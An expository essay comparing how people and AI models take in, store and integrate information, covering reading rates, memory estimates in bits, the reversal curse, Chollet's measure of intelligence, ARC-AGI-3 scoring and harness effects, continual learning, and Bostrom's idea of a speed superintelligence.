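In weather forecasting, data assimilation means merging new observations with a computer model's existing estimate. Suppose the model estimates the temperature in a town at 20 °C, with an error variance of 4. A thermometer there reads 23 °C, with an error variance of 1. If the two errors are independent and neither source is biased, calculating the best weighted average takes three steps.

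1. The weight on the observation is the model's variance divided by the total, 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.
2. The new estimate is 20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4.
3. The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The combined estimate is closer to the thermometer's reading because the thermometer is the more reliable source. The combined estimate is also more reliable than either source alone, since even a poor estimate contains some information.

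The same method can correct the estimate for a place that has no thermometer. Suppose the model estimates 18 °C for a neighbouring town, also with a variance of 4. Its errors in the two towns have a covariance of 3 because it tends to be too cold or too warm in both at once. The weight for the second town is 3 / (4 + 1) = 0.6, so its estimate rises to 18 + 0.6 × 3 = 19.8, and its variance falls from 4 to 2.2. This is a simple numerical form of integration, because one fact has changed the answer to a question about something else. If the covariance were 0, the second estimate would stay at 18.

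In Piaget's terms, the calculation is assimilation without accommodation. It changes the estimated temperatures but leaves the model's equations unchanged, even if the model makes the same error every day.

### How fast information comes in

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute, and most read between 175 and 300. The average for fiction, which has shorter words, was 260. Brysbaert agrees with earlier researchers that nobody can exceed 1,000 words per minute without losing much of the meaning, because the eyes take in little text at each pause and need time to move.

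Reading speed also depends on what counts as reading. The researcher Ronald Carver proposed five reading gears: 138 words per minute for memorising a text, 200 for learning it, 300 for ordinary reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for finding a particular word. Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate gears beyond the difference between reading a text and scanning it.

Language models receive text much faster than people can read it. A context window of one million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words, which a model can process within minutes and an average reader would need more than 52 hours to read. Training involves far more text. Ten trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model, would take one person about 60,000 years to read without a break.

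To compare reading with other activities, researchers convert speeds into bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) starts with an expert typist who copies 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists are much slower when they copy random characters, which they can't predict.

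Memory contests give similar rates. A pack of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders, so specifying the order takes about 226 bits. One champion memorised a shuffled pack in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that people operate at around 10 bits per second in a wide range of tasks, though their table lists higher rates for some, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading.

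The eye receives far more than that. It has about six million cone cells, each able to transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. The rate at which a person takes in information therefore depends greatly on whether we measure it at the cones, in the optic nerve or in the person's behavior.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lowest of these figures, 10 bits per second, includes only differences that change the outcome of the task. In typing, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't. So the figure isn't an estimate of everything the brain is doing while someone types.

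### How much people and models store

Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) estimated the contents of long-term memory from people's performance instead of from the structure of the brain. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) describes the method. In experiments by Landauer and others, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later, they took tests, often multiple-choice, in which even a vague memory would help. The researchers often compared the participants' scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to correct for lucky and intelligent guesses. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided by the study time.

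The rate was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this adds up to a little more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that Landauer's other methods gave totals of the same order of magnitude. They also note that his work drew a detailed critique, to which he replied. The experiments didn't cover physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

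A billion bits is tiny compared with the brain's hardware. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10^14 connections between neurons by 5 bits each to get an upper limit of 5 × 10^14 bits, half a million times Landauer's total. They consider this a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of connections would produce a working brain. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have so much more hardware than they need for storage. If so, the spare capacity might matter more for integrating information than for retaining it.

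Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an English speaker knows about English. For each part of the language, they subtracted the learner's uncertainty after learning from the uncertainty before. Their best guess for the whole language was 12.5 million bits, with lower and upper estimates of about 0.8 million and 41 million. Word meanings accounted for 12 million bits of the best guess. They calculated this by assuming 40,000 words, each with a position in a 300-dimensional space, and one bit per dimension.

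Researchers usually measure how much a language model can store in bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes training hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on data sets of increasing size. Some of the data was random, so the models could do well on it only by memorising. The amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, models that had reached their limit began to memorise less about particular texts and generalise more. Reaching the limit may therefore lead a model to learn patterns that apply to new cases.

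Other experiments produced lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with invented facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to learn random labels stored only about 0.78 bits per parameter. The highest of the three figures is more than four times the lowest, so a model's capacity depends on what it has to store and how researchers train it.

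A model may also store a fact that it can't recall when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the article's text leading up to it. It counted the fact as known only if the model also did well on four differently worded questions about it.

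OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer at once. When models could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of your tongue. Retention therefore varies even within one model, depending on the hint in the question and the time allowed for an answer.

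### Why these numbers do not share one scale

All of these estimates except reading speed are in bits, but that doesn't make them comparable, because the number of bits in a message depends on what the receiver considered possible beforehand. The order of a pack of cards gives 226 bits to someone who knows only that the pack has been shuffled, and none to someone who watched the dealer arrange it.

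The estimates also measure different things. Zheng and Meister count choices between possible actions, while Landauer measures the advantage on a test after a delay. The figure for the brain's connections covers physical states, whether or not they store anything a person has learned.

Dividing Landauer's 2 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's 10 therefore doesn't show that people retain a fifth of what they take in. The 10 comes partly from experts performing tasks they have practised for years. It also includes memory contests, in which the champions had already retained the material for several minutes.

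Storage figures for people and models are not directly comparable. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a small model with one billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits, more than three times Landauer's figure for a human lifetime. But the model's figure is the most it could store after training on random data, while Landauer's is what ordinary people had kept from experience. A fair comparison would give both the same material and the same test. Even then, the total stored would not measure sample efficiency, which depends on how many examples each needed.

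Bits also don't measure how useful information is. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for English syntax, the rules for putting words together in sentences, is 697 bits. By that estimate, the champion who memorised 1,467 random digits in five minutes stored more than twice as much information as all of English syntax contains. Knowing the digits helps someone answer almost no questions except what the digits were, whereas knowing syntax helps a speaker produce and understand any number of new sentences. Taking in information quickly or storing a lot of it is therefore weak evidence of integrating it.

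### Databases, weather models, a mnemonist and a student

A database takes in information quickly and can return it exactly. Suppose an airline adds an Oslo-Madrid flight to its timetable database. A program that searches for connections can now find a route from Bergen to Lisbon that nobody entered. This is integration by the measure above, because the new flight changed the answer to an unseen question. But it happens only for kinds of question that a programmer anticipated. The program can't infer that hotels in Madrid may want more staff who speak Norwegian. Anyone who claims that a system integrates information should therefore state the range of questions for which it does so.

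The weather model integrates new information well within its own subject, since one thermometer reading can correct its estimates for many places. It retains information less well, because it keeps only the reading's effect on its current estimate, which fades as the weather changes. A reading that improves this week's forecast won't improve next year's unless forecasters use it to correct the model itself.

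Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist, spent almost thirty years studying a man he called S., who turned each word or number into a vivid image and often imagined the images placed along a familiar street. S. could repeat long lists of words or numbers, forwards or backwards, and could still recall some lists more than fifteen years later. Yet he once memorised a table without noticing the pattern in its rows, which ran 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5, 3 4 5 6 and so on. He also struggled with poetry and abstract passages, because the image each word called up distracted him from the meaning of the whole.

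S. had exceptional retention but integrated this material poorly. Someone who noticed the pattern in the table would have had far less to remember and could also have supplied the next row. S. was one unusual man whose difficulty came from the particular way he remembered things, so his case doesn't show that a good memory harms understanding in general.

A student who understands a proof may show the opposite profile. The usual proof that √2 is not a fraction starts from the assumption that it equals a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and so is a. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is also even. But a and b can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms, so no such fraction exists.

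Reciting these lines shows only retention. A better test is to ask the student to prove that √3 is not a fraction, which needs the same argument with multiples of 3 in place of even numbers, and then to explain why the argument fails for √4, which is 2. It fails because a² can be a multiple of 4 when a is not, as when a is 2. A student who can do both has assimilated the proof even if they have forgotten its wording, because they can reconstruct it. The proof is also so short that a fast reader has almost no advantage in learning it.

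### Facts that a model learns in only one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models of the time often couldn't reverse a fact in this way. The researchers invented facts about fictitious people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each.

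The largest version learned each fact only in the order the training sentences stated it. When they gave the description before the name, it supplied the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they gave the name first, it never answered the same kind of question correctly, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Larger data sets, different models and training examples that stated other facts in both orders did not help.

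Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence was weaker because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained.

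The models could easily reverse a fact in the context window, so they could integrate a fact that they would not retain. The same kind of model also retained facts from training that it had not integrated. In terms of the bridge notice test, the models did well with the text in context and achieved none of the possible gain without it.

The usual explanation is the direction of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a model learning to predict the next word from "A is B" is trained to produce B after A, but not A after B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments. Its models failed even though they had learned how a relation and its inverse fit together, and training on facts in both orders largely removed the failure.

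Researchers can now reduce the problem in other ways. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. This counts against the view that left-to-right models can never reverse what they learn. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, also have less trouble with reversal. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) cites recent analyses showing that they still have some reversal failures.

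A model can answer a reversed question correctly without having integrated the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models whose training had made them better at reversal. They found little evidence that the models had a single representation of each fact that worked in both directions. Instead, the models seemed to store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries, as someone might memorise French to English and English to French from two lists. Such a model would pass a reversal test through retention alone, so testers also need questions that go beyond swapping A and B.

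The newest leading models in Calderon and colleagues' study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are older than GPT-6 Astra. The study's 13 models still did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but they were just as good at picking the right answer from a list for reverse questions as for direct ones. This suggests that much of the remaining problem is in recalling facts rather than storing them. Reasoning before answering helped particularly with reverse questions.

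The failure is therefore much less complete than in the 2023 experiments, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Calderon and colleagues asked about real facts, which may have appeared in both orders in a model's training data. Researchers would have to repeat the original experiment on current models, using newly invented facts, to find out whether these models can reverse a fact learned in only one order.

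## Comparing how efficiently people and software learn

Sample efficiency measures how few examples or actions a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one student needs 20 exercises to reach 80% correct and another needs 60, the first is three times as sample-efficient at that level. The second may still reach 95% with fewer exercises than the first, so a comparison has to specify both the task and the target level.

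Comparing how people and software learn also requires terms that mean the same thing for both. Chen objects to one dictionary definition of intelligence partly because "learn well" can mean different things for a person and a program. "Learns faster" has the same problem, since the comparison depends on whether we measure learning per hour, per example, per unit of energy or per copy of the system.

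### A child and a language model

Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. That is 24 to 84 million words by age 12. The companies behind the strongest AI models rarely publish comparable figures, but Alibaba reports training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). At three quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words, or between 320,000 and 1.1 million times what a child hears by age 12.

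The best public figures on training energy are for an older model. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024 took 30.84 million hours of chip time on chips that draw up to 700 watts, which is up to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling. A brain running at 20 watts, the figure used in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, uses about 2,100 kilowatt-hours over 12 years.

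| What we count | Child up to age 12 | Large language model | Which needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of input | 24 to 84 million | About 27 trillion | Child |
| Time | 12 years | Weeks or months | Model |
| Energy for learning | About 2,100 kWh | Up to 21.6 million kWh | Child |
| Energy for learning, per copy, if a million copies run | About 2,100 kWh | Up to 22 kWh | Model |

The last row reverses the one above it because a company trains a model only once. Every child must learn language from the beginning, but a new copy of a trained model starts with everything the original learned. Above roughly 10,000 copies, the training energy per copy falls below the child's total, though running the copies takes additional energy.

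None of these rows measures efficiency alone, because the child and the model end up with different skills. Qwen3's training text covers more than 100 languages, a lot of computer code and far more facts than any 12-year-old knows. The child also learns from seeing, touching and talking to people, which a word count leaves out.

BabyLM gets closer to a fair comparison by limiting the training text. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning entries, whose training text contained at most 100 million words, outperformed models trained on trillions. So a program can learn much of how English works from about as many words as a child hears. But developers can run a model through the same text many times, so it may process far more words than the text contains. A measure of learning efficiency therefore also depends on whether repeated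 passes count as new experience.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet tries to settle what a fair comparison should take into account. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and each of the definition's four terms rules out a way to score well without learning efficiently.

- **Scope** is the range of tasks the claim covers. Without it, a program that quickly picks up new board games and nothing else would look as intelligent as one that can pick up anything.
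- **Priors** are what the system knows before the learning starts. A chess program whose developers wrote in the best opening moves needs less practice, but the credit belongs to the developers.
- **Experience** is the information the system receives while it learns. With unlimited practice, even a poor learner can become very skilled.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the test situations differ from the training situations. A pupil whose exam repeats last week's exercises can pass by memory alone.

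Leaving out some detail, the formula is:

intelligence = average, over the tasks in the scope, of [value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The full version also averages over the different courses of training that could lead to each skill. Priors and experience are both expressed as fractions of the information needed for a solution. Suppose two learners master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with 0.1 of the information needed and gains 0.2 through practice, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second starts with 0.5 and gains 0.1 through practice, so it scores 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 1. A test that counted only practice would rank the second learner higher because it needed less.

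Chollet measures generalisation difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter also use. He takes the length of the shortest program that handles the test situations when given the best solution to the training situations as a starting point, and divides it by the length of the shortest program without that help. The ratio is close to 0 if the training solution also works on the test situations, and 1 if it doesn't help.

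Gurevich's *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) shows that this ratio depends heavily on the programming language. Suppose the two lengths are 1 bit and 100 bits, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.01. In a language that needs a million more bits for each program, the lengths are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 bits and the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same reference machine problem, but it is worse here because a fixed number of extra bits can move a ratio from one end of its range to the other.

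Even with a single fixed language that has as little built-in knowledge as possible, nobody could compute a system's score, because no program can approximate Kolmogorov complexity to within a fixed error. Gurevich doesn't think this matters much to Chollet's approach, which in his view uses the mathematics as inspiration. The four terms still work as a checklist for judging an experiment.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has a more basic objection. When Gurevich asked him about Chollet's definition, he replied that anyone who models intelligence should say which real phenomenon the model captures, and he didn't see which one Chollet's does. Gurevich himself doubts that learning efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, though he accepts that it is a sign of it. An elderly surgeon who now learns slowly may have excellent judgement, which doesn't count as intelligence under Chollet's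 definition, so the definition is best read as describing one important ability.

### Does evolution count as training?

If priors count against a learner, much of people's apparent efficiency may come from evolution. Infants seem to be born with some expectations about the world, or to develop them very early. These expectations, which psychologists call core knowledge, include the ideas that the world contains separate objects, that some objects pursue goals, and that things have number and position. A language model starts with random weights, so perhaps its training should be compared with evolution and childhood together.

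This is partly right, but evolution can't have given children anything like a model's training text. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits. That is too little for trillions of words, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution could supply a good way of learning and a few very useful assumptions, which may take up little space and still greatly reduce the number of examples a child needs. Chollet thinks people are probably neither blank slates nor collections of special-purpose programs.

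Whether a comparison should account for what people inherit from evolution depends on its purpose. Someone choosing between a person and a program for a new job needs to know how fast each will learn it with the priors they already have, and where those priors came from doesn't matter. Testing whether brains use a better learning method than AI training does requires accounting for the priors, or at least giving both sides similar ones.

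Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a simple platform game with ladders, enemies, spikes and a key, and gave players no instructions. People finished it in about two minutes. Other players tried versions with the same rules but different graphics. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, they took more than twice as long, because nothing looked like a ladder or a key. Players were slower still when the pictures misled them, for example when something dangerous looked like ice cream.

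General expectations mattered more than knowing what a key is for. When the researchers also hid which parts of the screen were objects and which objects behaved alike, players took over 20 minutes. They were now at least ten times slower, although neither the rules nor their ability to learn had changed.

A reinforcement learning program needed millions of actions to solve a game of this kind, while people needed a few thousand. But the program did about equally well when only the textures changed, because it had no prior knowledge about what the graphics meant. So priors explain a large part of the human advantage, though probably not all of it. Even in 20 minutes, a person can press only tens of thousands of keys, far fewer than the program's millions of actions. Players in the hardest version also still had some prior knowledge, such as what a video game is.

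### Learning a language from one grammar book

Giving people and models the same new material also makes the comparison fairer. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) does this with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received a grammar book of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. One of the researchers studied the same materials and took the same translation test.

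The test scored translations by how many short sequences of letters they shared with a correct translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The person scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 translating into Kalamang, while the best model scores were 44.7 and 45.8. A few months later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold the whole book in its context window, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person did.

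A model that can take in a grammar book in a minute or so and then translate as well as someone who has studied it looks like a very fast learner. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave models the book's translated example sentences and its explanations of the rules separately. Almost all the improvement came from the examples, and the results were much the same for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation model that they trained on the example sentences did about as well as a language model with the entire book.

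So the models had mostly learned from a small set of sentence pairs. In terms of the four stages, they took in the hundreds of pages of explanation but hardly used them when translating. Grammar explanations did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

The comparison with people is incomplete because only one person took the original test, and he already knew a good deal about languages. Nobody tested how well he would have done with the examples alone, so he may have relied on them too. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer one might make better use of the explanations. Still, the result shows that a good score after reading a book isn't enough to tell what the reader learned from it.

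### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games designed to measure learning of this kind. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and it follows most of his checklist. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal. Later levels of each game require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

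To keep priors similar, the designers allow only core knowledge, such as objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things act with a purpose. They forbid numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players therefore don't get the help that pictures of keys and ladders gave in Dubey's experiment, but they can still use the more general expectations about objects, which helped people most. This makes the games fairer to people than a randomly designed environment would be.

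For scoring, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures experience as the number of actions a player takes when first encountering a game. Looking at the screen, thinking and writing notes don't count.

1. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the human baseline is the middle number of actions among those who completed it.
2. The model's efficiency on a level is the baseline divided by its own number of actions. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 has an efficiency of 0.1.
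3. The efficiency is squared, which gives this model 1% for the level. Beating the baseline earns a little extra, up to a limit.
4. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight and the last has 5/15.
5. The total score is the average over all games. A model can't make up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others.

The squaring makes scores easy to misread. A model that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions gets 25%, the same as one that matches the baseline on levels worth a quarter of the total weight and fails the rest. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%.

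A score of 100% is also well above what most people achieve. Every game is solvable by people in the sense that at least two of the ten testers finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rules would lead us to expect one well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says humans reliably score over 90%, which is hard to reconcile with those rules.

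### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A finished level scores at least 4%, so the model can't have finished more than about an eighth of the levels, by weight. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the best score at the time as 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation revised its figures in April, after changing the baseline from the second-best of ten players to the middle one.

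Scores rose slowly at first and then very fast. Alberto lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, nearly four times the previous record, and solved five games that no model had solved before. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

All of these scores come from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each screen and controls how much of the earlier turns the model can see. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. Astra's scores with both harnesses were records when ARC Prize published them. ARC Prize also published results for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts.

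| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

### Why the harness matters so much

The difference between the two columns comes from memory. OpenAI described the problem in July after investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Its models reason in private before each reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

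OpenAI ran the same model on the public games, but kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and summarised older material instead of deleting it (called compaction). With these changes, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter makes the same two changes for Astra. On games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, runs with it were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

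Since the model is the same in both columns, the 37-point gap between the best scores can't come from a difference in the ability to work out rules. With the Standard harness, Astra has to select what to write down and can rely only on those notes later, like a person with amnesia playing with a notebook. Astra is good at this, and ARC Prize describes the compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the controls and its unfinished plans. But the Standard score combines the ability to learn a game with the separate skill of keeping good notes.

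TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from handling the history well. ARC Prize's results for Astra don't separate the effects of the two changes.

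The adapter gives a fairer comparison between Astra and people, because people who tested the games could remember what they had been thinking. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all the same way. TNW admits that its own launch coverage, like much of the press, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%.

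A harness can also give a model too much help. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark. In early tests with a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that helped only with games of a certain kind.

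### Is Astra a more efficient learner than people?

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected them to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve.

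People are still ahead on cost. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 a game before small bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, but that figure isn't comparable with Astra's cost, which also includes hardware and OpenAI's profit.

The count of actions also excludes anything that happened before the first game. Astra's training may have involved more text than a person could read in tens of thousands of years. A system can be very inefficient over its whole history and still need few examples for each new task because of what it has already learned. An adult who has played games since childhood has the same advantage on a smaller scale. ARC-AGI-3 measures only how efficiently a system learns each new game, which is the part that matters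 to someone with a new task.

A more serious problem is that Astra may have trained on games much like these. Opus 5 and Astra both came out months after the format became public, so their developers could have generated thousands of similar games for training. The models would then have had more relevant practice than the people did. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 correctly assumed which number stood for which colour in those puzzles, though the instructions didn't mention the benchmark or the colours.

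This time, ARC Prize took its official scores from private games that it deliberately made different from the public ones, and it attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. But Opus 5's result was less impressive on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two rivals, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

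As Ning says, we would expect this pattern from training on a genre, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. His benchmark is also a small sample of a few dozen games, and it doesn't cover Astra. For now, the action counts are good evidence that Astra learns small, rule-based games as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize sees Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

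### Do models keep learning after release?

A person who masters a game can still play it days later. Astra's weights don't change when it works out how to play a game, so the next copy has to work it out again unless someone gives it the first copy's notes.

Software has an advantage over people in sharing what it learns, since one copy's notes are available to every other copy at once. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, had GPT-5.6 write down what it learned from the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then gave the notes to Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model. According to Agno, which was testing its own product, the smaller model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42, and it used a third as much text per game. If the notes covered the same games, this is closer to following a walkthrough than to learning how to learn.

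Notes also preserve mistakes, because a model that writes down a wrong guess may treat it as a fact for the rest of the game. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that reviews its notes after each level and each defeat, and scores its confidence in every entry from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). People make such distinctions without much effort, but a programmer had to build them into this agent.

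Developers can also update the weights of a model that is already in use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that it records which suggested edits users accept, uses that data to retrain the model that makes the suggestions, and releases new versions several times a day. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. So models can keep learning after release, at least when the skill is narrow and users provide constant feedback. But the company decides what the model learns from, and all users get the same version, so the model doesn't learn the details of one person's project as a new colleague would.

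A general model is harder to update because new training can damage old skills. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. Modern training methods reduce the damage. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that models that learned a new task by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models that learned it equally well from sample answers.

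Current systems mostly lack a way to turn notes into lasting skill. After a few hundred games, a person has better instincts for the next one and no longer needs to look anything up. A model with notes from a few hundred games has to find the relevant ones and fit them into its context window every time. Without those notes, it learns the next game no better than it did on the day of its release.

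## Whether fast assimilation is enough for superhuman intelligence

A chatbot can read a long contract in a minute. Someone watching may conclude that a system that learns this fast must be more intelligent than people, or soon will be. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The system assimilates information faster than any human.
2. So it learns more than a human in the same time.
3. Whatever learns more becomes more capable across domains.
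4. So the system is superhumanly intelligent, or soon will be.

Here "superhumanly intelligent" means performing better than a stated group of people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The conclusion that a fast learner is superhumanly intelligent is much more plausible for some systems than for others, so we begin with the most favourable case.

### A human mind running much faster

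The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses such a case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds:

- A **speed superintelligence** can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
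- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system.
- A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

A physicist whose mind ran 10,000 times faster than normal could read a ten-hour book in under four seconds and do four years of thinking in three and a half hours. Her memory and reasoning would speed up along with her reading, so every stage of assimilation would be faster. She would also have the full breadth of a human mind, so the speed would help with everything she could do by thought alone.

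She would even beat a large team at some tasks whose steps must be done in order. If a proof has 1,000 such steps and each takes an ordinary colleague an hour, she would finish it in six minutes, while a thousand colleagues would need 1,000 hours, the same as one working alone.

Her only advantage is speed, though. An ordinary physicist with 10,000 hours for each of hers would get the same results. Most comparisons of intelligence set a time limit, so it is reasonable to call her superhuman, but she wouldn't solve any problem that was beyond a person with unlimited time.

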